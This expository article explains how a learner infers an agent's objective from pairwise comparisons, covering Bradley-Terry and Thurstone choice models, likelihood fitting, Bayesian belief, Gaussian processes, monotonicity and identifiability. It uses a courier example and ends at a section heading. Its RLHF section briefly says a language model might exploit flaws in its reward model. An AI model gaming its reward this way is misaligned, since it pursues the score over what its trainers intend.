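# Learning an agent's objective from pairwise comparisons

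## The problem and the three ways of questioning an agent

Preference learning from pairwise comparisons is a way to work out what someone wants by repeatedly asking which of two options they prefer. Statisticians and psychologists developed it. In *Paired Comparisons*, the statistician Ralph Bradley lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as its most notable uses. Engineers have since used it to tune controllers, and AI companies use it to train chatbots.

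Every application has an agent and a learner. The agent, which may be a person, a company, a controller or an AI model, acts on an objective, a function that ranks the options open to it. The learner is the person or algorithm trying to learn this function, which it cannot observe directly. A shopper may never have put the trade-off between price and quality into numbers, and a firm may prefer to keep its costs private. So the learner asks questions and infers the objective from the answers. The objective is called a utility or reward when higher values are better, and a cost when lower values are better.

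Take a courier who judges each route by two things, the time and the money it saves compared with the usual route. The courier's utility for a route is

u = 0.7 × time saved + 0.3 × money saved.

The numbers 0.7 and 0.3 are the feature weights, which determine how much each measurable property counts. The learner can measure both properties of any route and knows that the weights add up to 1, but it doesn't know either weight.

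### What the learner can ask

A value query returns a number for one option. The courier would answer 1.7 for a route that saves 2 units of time and 1 of money, and the learner could calculate both weights from that number alone. People can rarely answer so precisely. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, a 2026 paper on combining many people's preferences, rules out value queries because they are "typically too much to ask". They suit simulators and meters better. For example, a simulation of a chemical plant might output only the running cost of the settings an engineer enters.

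A best-response query returns the option the agent would choose from everything available in a given situation. In an auction of several goods, the learner announces prices and the bidder replies with the bundle it would buy. *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (2020) calls this a demand query, the term used in auction theory. Sometimes the learner has only a record of such choices. For example, a transport planner with an old travel survey may know that a commuter took the bus when a car and a train were also available, but cannot go back and ask the commuter for scores.

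A comparison query shows an agent two options and returns only which one it prefers. The answer is 1 if u(A) is at least u(B), and 0 otherwise. Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences*, consider a case where the learner has only these answers. Several agents each control part of one system, and the learner can observe neither their costs nor their best responses. Krupa and Bemporad expect that, in practice, each agent will try two controllers on the running system and report which it prefers. In their simulations, the answers came from a known cost function.

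With a linear utility like the courier's, only the difference between the two options matters. Suppose the first route is better by 1 unit of time and worse by 2 units of money. The utility difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so the courier should prefer the first route. The learner doesn't know the weights, which we can write as w for time and 1 − w for money. When the courier chooses the first route, the learner can infer that w − 2(1 − w) is at least zero, so w is at least 2/3. This one answer narrows the possible range of w from 0–1 to 2/3–1.

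*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions* (2026) turns this into a loop in which the learner designs a pair, observes the agent's choice, discards every utility function that contradicts it, and uses the remaining functions to design the next pair. The procedure assumes the agent never answers wrongly.

### What the learner wants to find out

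The number of answers a learner needs depends on how they will be used. One use is to predict the agent's next choice. For this task, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, measure error as the probability that the estimated and true utilities rank a new pair differently, where the new pair comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Recovering the objective is a stricter aim, for which they measure the distance between the estimated and true weights.

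Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed at prediction but fail at recovery even when the agent makes no errors. Their proof uses pairs in which one option is better in every respect. Suppose the courier sees only pairs in which one route saves both more time and more money. The courier always takes the better route, but so would a courier with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. After a thousand such answers, the learner can predict the next one perfectly but has learned nothing about the weights, so it cannot reliably predict the courier's choice when a pair trades time against money.

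Something similar happened with a well-known forecast in transport economics. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed commuters, modelled their individual choices and forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%. In 1975 the true figure was 6.2%. Looking back in Access Magazine, McFadden wrote that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. Since parts of the model were wrong even though the total was accurate, a planner who used it to decide how many car parks the stations needed could have made a serious mistake.

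A learner may also want to find only the option that the agent likes best. It can then ignore the order of the poor options, but it must get close comparisons among the best ones right, and a model that correctly predicts 99% of random pairs can still get those wrong. With 100 routes and error-free answers, a knockout contest finds the favourite in 99 comparisons. Putting all 100 in order can take 525 or more, because each answer at best halves the number of orders still possible. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) shows that, under fairly broad conditions on the errors, the number of comparisons needed to find the best option still grows only in proportion to the number of options when some answers are wrong.

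Knowing something about the objective can shorten the search further. If the courier's menu consists of one route that saves 3 units of time and another that saves 3 units of money, a learner who knows only that the weight on time is at least 2/3 already knows that the courier prefers the first route. Designers of recommendation systems can use this. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) distinguishes learning a full preference model from learning enough to make a near-optimal recommendation. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations* (2025), a mediator between two negotiating parties looks for a contract that neither could improve on without hurting the other, and can stop long before learning everything that either party wants.

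However, trying to learn less does not always save many questions. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) studies voters who each have a favourite point on a line and, on either side of it, prefer options closer to it. In the worst case, learning only the group's overall ranking takes almost as many questions as learning every voter's complete preferences.

### When the same question gets different answers

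Discarding every weight that contradicts an answer is risky if the courier sometimes picks the worse route. After one mistake on the pair described above, the learner would conclude that the weight on time is below 2/3 and permanently discard the true value of 0.7.

Random utility models deal with this by adding noise. At each comparison the agent acts as if option A were worth u(A) plus a random amount, and option B were worth u(B) plus another random amount, and picks whichever total is larger. The chance of choosing A is then

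P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two random amounts. It equals one half when the utilities are equal and rises towards 1 as A's advantage grows.

Different choices of noise give different models. If each random amount follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many values, F becomes the logistic function. This is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. For the courier it reads

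P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (u(A) − u(B)))).

With a utility difference of 0.1, the exponent is −1 and the courier picks the first route about 73% of the time. A difference of 0.2 raises this to 88%, and a difference of 0.5 to 99.3%. The factor of 10 sets how consistent the courier is. With a factor of 1, the same difference of 0.1 would give 52%, which is close to chance. With a factor of 100, the courier would almost always pick the route with the higher utility.

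The original model has no features. Each item i has a positive strength π_i, and beats item j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). The courier's version makes the logarithm of the strength a weighted sum of measured properties, which lets the learner estimate the strengths of routes that nobody has yet compared. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley–Terry model* credits this extension to A. Springall.

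The psychologist Louis Thurstone had used Gaussian noise instead. If the noise on each option is independent and has the same standard deviation s, then

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In practice the two models usually give very similar fits, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The courier shows where they part. If s is such that a difference of 0.1 again gives 73%, a difference of 0.2 gives 89% instead of 88%. At a difference of 0.5, though, the Gaussian courier picks the worse route about once in 1,000 times and the logistic courier about once in 150. A single surprising answer on a lopsided pair therefore counts for more under Thurstone's model.

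Hamilton and colleagues also relay a psychological argument for each model, Gaussian and logistic. Suppose an impression of an option arises from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the noise is Gaussian in the limit. If only the strongest one counts, the noise typically follows the Gumbel distribution, which gives the logistic model. Few people who fit the logistic model today have any such theory in mind. The model is convenient, and the Gaussian model seldom fits much better.

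Researchers agree less about what the noise represents. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts two views. Psychologists such as Thurstone treated choice itself as probabilistic, so the same person may answer the same question differently each time. McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and used the random term for everything the analyst had failed to observe. Both views lead to the same formulas, but they differ on whether repeating a question helps. If the courier wavers, asking twenty times and taking the majority answer will usually reveal the true preference, and Ge and colleagues' method for noisy answers relies on this kind of repetition. If the courier's answer depends on a steep hill that the learner never measured, all twenty answers will be the same, and repeating the question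 will add no information.

### From handwriting samples to language models

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the observation that people shown the same pair on different occasions give different answers. Thurstone used the proportion of answers each way to place items on a scale, and had in mind things like weights, children's drawings and the excellence of handwriting. No instrument measures the excellence of handwriting, so, as *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out, there is no objective test of whether a judgment of it is correct, only a count of how many judgments agree. The simplest version of the law assumes the same amount of noise for every item, and Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". The standard logistic model makes the same simplification. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published that model in 1928 as a way of rating chess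 players, but it got little notice until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952.

Developers began using comparisons to train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). They first train a model to imitate answers written by people. But good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct wording, so developers next collect pairs of answers and ask people to choose the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces one such pair, in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the human judge preferred that answer.

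The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that gives any answer a score. The standard version uses the logistic formula, replacing the difference in utilities with the difference in scores. The people who judge the answers are the agents here, and the reward model is an estimate of their objective. A last round of training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. This training includes a penalty for moving far from the version that learned by imitation, because the language model might otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way in 2022. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

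## Turning answers into an estimated objective

To estimate the objective, the learner first records the two options in each question, the answer, and anything about the situation that could have affected it. Krupa and Bemporad, for example, record what the other agents were doing, because an agent's choice between two controllers may depend on it. The learner then searches for the objective that best explains the whole record.

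The courier has already accepted a route that saves 1 unit of time and costs 2 extra units of money, so if the courier never makes mistakes, the weight on time, w, is at least 2/3. The learner now offers a route that saves 1 unit of time and costs 3 extra units of money, and the courier keeps the usual route. So w − 3(1 − w) is below zero, and the weight lies between 2/3 and 3/4.

### Maximum likelihood

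A courier who sometimes picks the worse route could have given these two answers with any weight, but some weights make them far more probable than others. The likelihood of a weight is the probability that a courier with that weight would give exactly the recorded answers. If mistakes on different questions are independent, the learner can multiply the probabilities of the separate answers:

L(w) = σ(10 × (3w − 2)) × σ(10 × (3 − 4w)).

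As before, σ is the logistic function and 10 is the courier's consistency factor. The terms 3w − 2 and 3 − 4w are each the utility of the option the courier chose minus the utility of the rejected option.

| Weight on time | Chance of accepting a loss of 2 | Chance of refusing a loss of 3 | Likelihood | Belief after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 13% |
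| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | under 1% |

The likelihood is highest at a weight of about 0.71. This maximum likelihood estimate happens to be close to the true value of 0.7.

With thousands of answers, the product becomes too small for a computer to store, so learners add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Most software flips the sign and minimises the total, which machine-learning researchers call the cross-entropy loss. An answer adds 0.01 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if the model assigned it 1%. Liu and colleagues point out that when the objective is linear, this procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, so standard statistics packages can do it.

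### Adding a penalty

If the learner stops after the courier's first answer, the likelihood keeps rising with w, so the best fit is the maximum weight, 1. The learner would conclude from one choice that the courier doesn't care about money at all. If the weights had no upper limit, there would be no best fit, because a larger weight would always make the answer slightly more likely.

The same thing happens when each item has its own score, as in the original Bradley-Terry model. An unbeaten chess player's best-fitting rating is infinite. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the exact condition for avoiding this, which goes back to a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Having comparisons that link all the items is not enough, as *Generalized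 Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses. If A beats B and B beats C, the comparisons link all three, but raising A's score always improves the fit.

Learners therefore usually add a penalty for extreme weights. If the courier's learner adds 2 × (w − 0.5)² to the loss, the estimate after one answer is 0.78 instead of 1. After both answers it is 0.71, the same to two decimal places as without the penalty. Krupa and Bemporad's penalty is 0.001 times the sum of the squared parameters. They also mention penalising absolute values, which tends to set unimportant weights to exactly zero. When each item has its own score, adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so a squared penalty also serves to select one set of scores, as *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) explains.

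### Why linear objectives are easier to fit

For a linear objective, the loss is a convex function of the weights. It is shaped like a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest possible value. The loss is convex because each answer's loss is a convex function of the utility difference, which is a weighted sum of feature differences. Adding these losses together, plus a squared penalty, keeps the total convex. The same argument covers models with one score per item, which is why *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* (2025) describes fitting the logistic model as straightforward.

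The second half of this argument fails for a neural network. The loss is still convex in the difference between two scores, a property that *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses in its theory, but the network computes each score by multiplying layers of parameters together. For example, suppose the score is a × b × time saved, and the answers fit best when a × b is 0.7. Then a = 1, b = 0.7 fits best, and so does a = −1, b = −0.7. Halfway between them, both parameters are zero, and the model gives each option in every comparison a probability of one half. The loss is higher there than at either solution, which couldn't happen if it were convex in the parameters. It therefore has at least two separate valleys. Larger networks have many more, some deeper than others, so the result of training depends on where it starts.

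Krupa and Bemporad face a mild version of this problem because they build part of each agent's estimated cost by multiplying a matrix of parameters by itself. They run 500 steps of Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and then up to 1,000 steps of L-BFGS, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose better steps. They also change the choice model. An agent who never errs gives a definite answer even when two options are almost identical, and the ordinary logistic formula can fit that answer only if the cost function is extremely steep there. So they divide the cost difference by a number that shrinks as the options get closer, which lets a small difference in cost count as a clear preference.

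*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the fit converges even when the choice model is wrong, so a smooth fit is not evidence that the model is right.

### From likelihood to belief

The estimate of 0.71 doesn't show how far off it might be. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every possible weight. It multiplies each weight's prior probability by the likelihood of the answers given that weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If it starts by giving each of the five weights in the table a 20% chance, the two answers raise the probability of 0.7 to 72% and lower those of 0.6 and 0.8 to 13% each.

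The same calculation works for the whole range from 0 to 1. If every weight is equally likely at the start, the true weight has an 8% chance of lying between 2/3 and 3/4. The two answers raise that chance to about 55%, and error-free answers would have raised it to 100%.

This caution lets the learner recover from a mistaken answer. If it offers the loss of 2 units again and the courier refuses, no weight fits both answers. The Bayesian learner then lowers its belief in 0.7 from 72% to 60% and raises its belief in 0.6 from 13% to 37%. A few more answers would show which weight fits better.

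A squared penalty in the previous step is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, and the penalised estimate is the peak of the resulting posterior distribution.

With one unknown weight, the learner can calculate the belief at a row of points, but with ten weights and ten points for each, it would need ten billion calculations. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves randomly through the possible weights and visits each region in proportion to its probability. The weights it visits are a sample of the belief, and the learner can also use their spread to choose its next question.

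### Objectives that aren't linear

Under a linear objective, more of a good thing is always better. Such an objective can't describe a courier who likes a moderately long route but dislikes both short and very long ones. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, designed an experiment to show this weakness. A robot played a kind of mini-golf in which it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and each of ten people privately gave eight targets different scores. The best shot under a linear objective is always at an extreme of speed and angle, so a robot with such an objective could never learn to aim for a target in the middle.

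Bıyık and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The learner chooses a rule, called a kernel, that sets how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated based on how similar the options are. An answer about one shot then also shifts the learner's utility estimates for other shots, with larger shifts for more similar shots. The learner doesn't have to decide in advance whether the utility function is a line, a curve or a series of bumps.

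After 15 well-chosen questions per person, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of new answers, against 62% for the linear model. The test had only five questions per person, so the difference is about six answers out of 50. The ratings are more convincing. People rated the shot that the robot had learned was best, and the average was 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear model. A Gaussian process that learned from random pairs also predicted only 62%, so the extra flexibility improved predictions only when the questions were well chosen. In simulations where the true objective was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process caught up.

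Flexibility also makes the calculations harder. A bell-shaped prior over functions, multiplied by the likelihood of a yes-or-no answer, no longer gives a bell-shaped belief. Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the peak of the belief and fits a bell curve with the same curvature there. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) describe a more exact alternative in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. For several common noise models, the belief is a skewed version of a Gaussian process, and a computer can draw samples from it directly. In either case, the learner needs a table with a row and a column for every option it has shown. The table is 30 × 30 after fifteen questions and has 40 billion entries after 100,000. Bıyık and colleagues also note that the method becomes slow when each option has many features, so someone still has to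 choose a few good ones.

**Learned features.** Katz and colleagues used drivers' answers to learn a feature missing from a hand-written set. They asked 15 licensed drivers to choose between simulated manoeuvres. The hand-written set had four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding the other car. They added a fifth, computed by a small neural network, and trained the network together with the feature weights on 70 of each driver's answers. On 75 new pairs, predictions improved for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

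This network had about 600 parameters, far more than the number of answers, so it was at serious risk of memorising them. To reduce that risk, Katz and colleagues trained it 40 times for each driver and kept the five versions that best predicted 30 held-back answers. This also protected against an unlucky starting point. Adding more than one learned feature brought no significant improvement.

**Trees.** It is hard to check what a neural network has learned, even though it may predict well. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) instead use a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions such as "is the altitude below 50?" with a fixed reward at each final branch, or leaf. Moving a question's threshold slightly usually has no effect, but a prediction can change abruptly when the threshold passes a data point, so gradient descent can't be used to fit the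 tree. They fit it in four stages instead. First, they use the logistic choice model to give each complete flight a score. Next, they set the reward in each leaf by averaging the scores of the flights that passed through it. They then grow the tree by repeatedly adding the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted choices, and finally prune questions that don't help enough.

They tested this on three simulated aircraft tasks with 1,000 comparisons each, using a known reward function rather than pilots to supply the answers. On a scale where random flying scores 0% and an autopilot that used the true reward scores 100%, autopilots trained on tree rewards scored between 88% and 96%, and those trained on neural network rewards scored close to 100%. The trees did worst on the task with a linear reward, perhaps because a tree can only approximate a slope with a series of steps.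 Both methods still performed well with a quarter of the data, or with around 20% of the answers wrong.

In return, people can read the tree. One tree with 17 leaves correctly learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50. It did not learn that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, because the smallest distance in any of its questions was 43.3. An engineer could see this gap and collect more comparisons at short distances.

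**Neural reward models.** Developers of language models usually start from a model that has already learned to represent text and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. This score is a weighted sum of the numbers the model uses to represent a question and answer. Liu and colleagues list 768 of these numbers for the small version of GPT-2 and 8,192 for the much larger LLaMA 70B. If the developers trained only the new layer's weights, the problem would still be convex. In practice they often train the entire network, which lets it learn new features but removes the guarantee of finding the best fit.

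These models also learn from far more answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes training on one set of 270,000 pairs, judged by an AI model, and another of 80,000. For its language model *Command A* (2025), Cohere trained a reward model on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on about 350,000 better ones. It went through each set only once, because the reward model memorised so much that its performance collapsed on a second pass. Using each pair once is common, but *RewardBench 2* cites several teams that got strong results from two or more passes.

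### When the winner's score falls

A learning method is monotone if adding an answer that favours A over B, or strengthening an existing one, never lowers A's score. Many methods don't guarantee this. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a linear model with two features can fail to be monotone.

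Suppose route A saves 1 unit of time, route B saves 2, and neither saves any money. This time the weights can take any value, and both start at zero. The courier picks A. The model can fit this choice only with a negative weight on time. With a consistency factor of 1 and a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, the new weight is −0.40. A's score falls from 0 to −0.40 and B's falls to −0.80. Route C, which saves 1 unit of money and no time, stays at 0, so A now ranks below C even though the courier chose A and was never asked about C.

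The learner calculated correctly. If time and money are all that matter to the courier, choosing the slower route is evidence that the courier dislikes saving time, and A's score should fall. But the courier may have picked A for its scenery, which the learner doesn't measure, and the model then wrongly attributes the choice to time. Fageot and colleagues also worry about trust, because people who see an honest answer hurt the option they prefer might stop answering or start answering tactically.

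The original logistic model with a squared penalty and a generalised version that accepts graded answers, such as "slightly better", both avoid the problem by giving each item its own score. But an item nobody has compared always gets a score of zero, so the learner can't evaluate new options.

Fageot and colleagues prove that some models can use a comparison to judge similar options without ever lowering the winner's score. In their simplest example, a YouTube video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and an individual score for the video. A win raises the video's own score and can also raise its channel's score, which helps the learner judge other videos on that channel. They also allow a penalty that pulls the scores of similar options together. They liken each comparison to a heat pump, with heat standing for score. The pump moves heat from the loser to the winner, and some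 heat leaks to similar options, but the winner never ends up colder than before.

A general condition on XᵀX guarantees monotonicity. X has one column of features for each option, so XᵀX is the table of feature similarities between all pairs of options. For every positive number λ, the inverse of XᵀX + λI must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each of its rows must add up to more than zero. Routes A and B fail this condition because B's row adds up to less than zero whenever λ is below 1. Fageot and colleagues drew features at random and checked a somewhat looser condition that also guarantees monotonicity. The features were much less likely to pass when there were many options and few features, which is the usual situation in practice.

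Adding an individual score for each option helps because the score can absorb whatever the features miss, such as the scenery on route A. In a simulated test with 25 options and 500 comparisons, a model with both features and individual scores was more accurate than models with only one of the two, although the test favoured the combined model because the data was generated from it. Individual scores shouldn't explain too much, since the learner can't carry them over to new options.

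Large language models don't have this protection. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on pairs of answers and measured the answers' scores before and after each training step. The preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose.

They do prove a weaker guarantee for a broad class of methods that includes direct preference optimization. If training has settled at a clear low point of the loss, adding a new comparison that favours A over B, with a small weight, won't shrink A's lead over B. For linear models with a suitable penalty, this holds for any weight. The routes above fit this pattern, since A fell but B fell further. In a language model, though, the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so if the preferred and rejected responses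 both become less likely, some other response that nobody judged must become more likely.

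## What the answers can and cannot reveal

A learner may be unable to work out the objective even with unlimited answers and a perfect fitting method. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite set of its answers, covering every pair, is enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Many objectives can't be identified in this sense, and sometimes the answers don't come from a single objective.

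### Error-free answers reveal only a ranking

Suppose three routes have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for a courier who never makes mistakes. After asking about every pair, the learner knows their order. But utilities of 1, 8 and 27 would have produced the same answers, and so would 1, 1.41 and 1.73. Applying any increasing function to the utilities, such as cubing them or taking their square roots, leaves every answer unchanged, so more answers can't rule these alternatives out.

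Two error-free answers narrowed the courier's weight on time to between 2/3 and 3/4, but only because the learner assumed that utility is a weighted sum of time and money. The weight describes how much money the courier would give up to save time, which affects how the courier ranks routes. A second courier whose utility is the cube of the same sum would make the same trade-offs, so only the learner's assumption rules this courier out.

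Other assumptions about structure can also help identify the reward function. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers an agent that ranks unfinished paths by adding the reward so far to the value it expects from the point reached. If preferences have this form, they determine the reward function except for its scale and zero point.

A ranking is enough to choose among the three routes, but not once chance is involved. Suppose a fourth route crosses a bridge that is open half the time. This route is as good as the best of the three when the bridge is open and as bad as the worst when it is closed. If the three routes have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, the bridge route has an average utility of 2, the same as the middle route. If the utilities are 1, 8 and 27, the bridge route averages 14 against the middle route's 8, and the courier should take the risk. If they are 1, 1.41 and 1.73,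 it averages 1.37 against 1.41, and the courier should refuse. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons don't give enough information to plan in environments with random events. Similarly, if one language model wins narrowly on most prompts and loses badly on a few, a list of winners can't show which model is better overall.

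### What mistakes reveal

A courier who sometimes picks the worse route gives the learner more information, because mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. If p is the share of times that the courier picks A, the learner can turn the logistic formula around:

u(A) − u(B) = (1/10) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

A choice rate of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the utility difference is about 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, logistic answers leave strictly less ambiguity than error-free ones. If the learner knows the consistency factor and can ask about any fragment of a path, including single steps, it can recover the reward for every step that could occur.

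Comparisons of complete journeys cannot distinguish between some reward functions. For example, suppose two reward functions are identical except that one gives the courier 5 extra points for arriving at the depot and deducts them when it leaves. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, both functions give the same total for every complete journey through the depot, so comparing complete journeys cannot show which one is correct.

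This method depends on knowing the shape of the noise. A choice rate of 99.3% implies a difference of 0.5 under the courier's logistic model, but 0.4 under Thurstone's Gaussian model when the two are scaled to agree at 73%. Even unlimited answers about a fixed set of options don't always show which shape is right. The method also requires the noise to come from one courier wavering, as Thurstone supposed. If 73% of couriers always pick A and the rest always pick B, the percentage measures how much couriers differ from one another and is little evidence of how strongly any of them prefers A.

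The noise must also affect every pair in the same way. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* multiplies each utility difference by how much attention the agent pays to that pair. An even split can then mean that two options are almost equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. For instance, readers who don't check facts may split evenly between a correct answer and a fluent one with a serious error. A learner that sees only the choices can't tell these cases apart. Extra measurements might help. In a dataset of perceptual judgments, people's response times carried information about the size of the difference between options that their choices alone did not.

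**Why the scale needs a convention.** If attention is equal on every pair, it only rescales the objective, as the courier's consistency factor does. Writing t and m for the differences in time and money, the formula uses

10 × (0.7t + 0.3m) = 7t + 3m.

A courier with a factor of 1 and weights of 7 and 3 would therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities. The data determine only the product of the consistency factor and the weights. A 73% choice rate shows only that the difference between the two options, multiplied by the factor, is 1. The learner can calculate that the difference itself is 0.1 because it already knows that the factor is 10.

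The learner has to choose a convention to separate the two. It can require the weights to add up to 1, as in the courier example, and estimate the factor. It can also set the factor to 1 and let the weights take any size, as developers usually do with reward models. Neither convention shows whether one courier cares more than another. If one courier's fitted weights are twice as large as another's, the first may have stronger preferences or may make fewer mistakes.

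### Comparing gambles

A learner can also measure strength of preference without relying on mistakes. Suppose the learner gives the worst of three routes a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. It then offers the courier a choice between the middle route for certain and a lottery that gives the best route with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the courier starts choosing the lottery when p reaches 0.8, the middle route has a utility of 0.8. Moving from the worst route to the middle one is worth four times as much as moving from the middle one to the best. Each error-free answer can halve the range of possible switching points, so ten answers locate the switch to within about 0.001.

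This calculation is valid if the courier satisfies the expected-utility axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the courier can rank any two lotteries, or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: the rankings contain no cycles.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
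- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the courier prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Its choices determine its utility function except for the scale and zero point, which are arbitrary in the same way as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to lotteries over paths.

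The agent must also understand and believe the stated probabilities. Even then, the resulting scale may not match the one a learner infers from the agent's mistakes. A courier who dislikes risk might demand a high chance of the best route before giving up the middle one, yet confuse the two routes no more often than anyone else.

### When no score fits the answers

Both methods assume that the agent has a utility function. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records instead. Each record contains a situation x, the chosen option and the rejected option. Let P(x, A, B) be the probability that a random record shows A chosen over B in situation x. The preference distribution is then

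ω(A over B, given x) = P(x, A, B) / (P(x, A, B) + P(x, B, A)).

This is the share of comparisons between A and B in situation x that A wins. It exists whether or not the agent has a utility function, but it is undefined for pairs that nobody compared.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a logistic model can represent the preference distribution exactly if, and only if, every option has a positive strength h such that

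P(x, A, B) / P(x, B, A) = h(x, A) / h(x, B)

for every pair in the data. The logarithm of h is the option's score. This condition links the pairs. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C, a choice rate of 86%. If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* states an equivalent test for a connected set of options. The logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around every loop.

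Developers can make the data pass this test by design. If they draw all the preferred answers from one source and all the rejected ones independently from another, a logistic model always fits. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second does. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the score is anybody's objective. If the sources are a strong and a weak language model, for example, the score measures how typical an answer is of the strong one. Pukdee and colleagues treat preferred answers made by editing rejected ones as a warning sign, because the two are then far from independent.

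**The closest logistic model.** If no logistic model fits exactly, maximum likelihood returns the closest one. To prove this, Pukdee and colleagues group the records by pair. For a pair that A wins with true probability p, and for which the model predicts q, the average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This equals a quantity that depends only on p, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q:

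p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The learner can't change the first quantity, so minimising the total loss means minimising the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

The closest model can still put options in the wrong order. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. A beats both B and C, so it is the obvious favourite. But if all three pairs appear equally often, the best logistic fit gives B the highest score and predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If A and B were compared twice as often as the other pairs, the fit would put A first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes a similar reversal, in which agents pay ten times as much attention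 to the choice between B and C as to the choice between A and C.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with 16 items. They altered a logistic preference distribution so that no logistic model could match it, but kept the closest logistic model the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the typical error in the scores, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because even the closest model gets some of those rates wrong. With the unaltered distribution, this error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

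### What a cycle destroys

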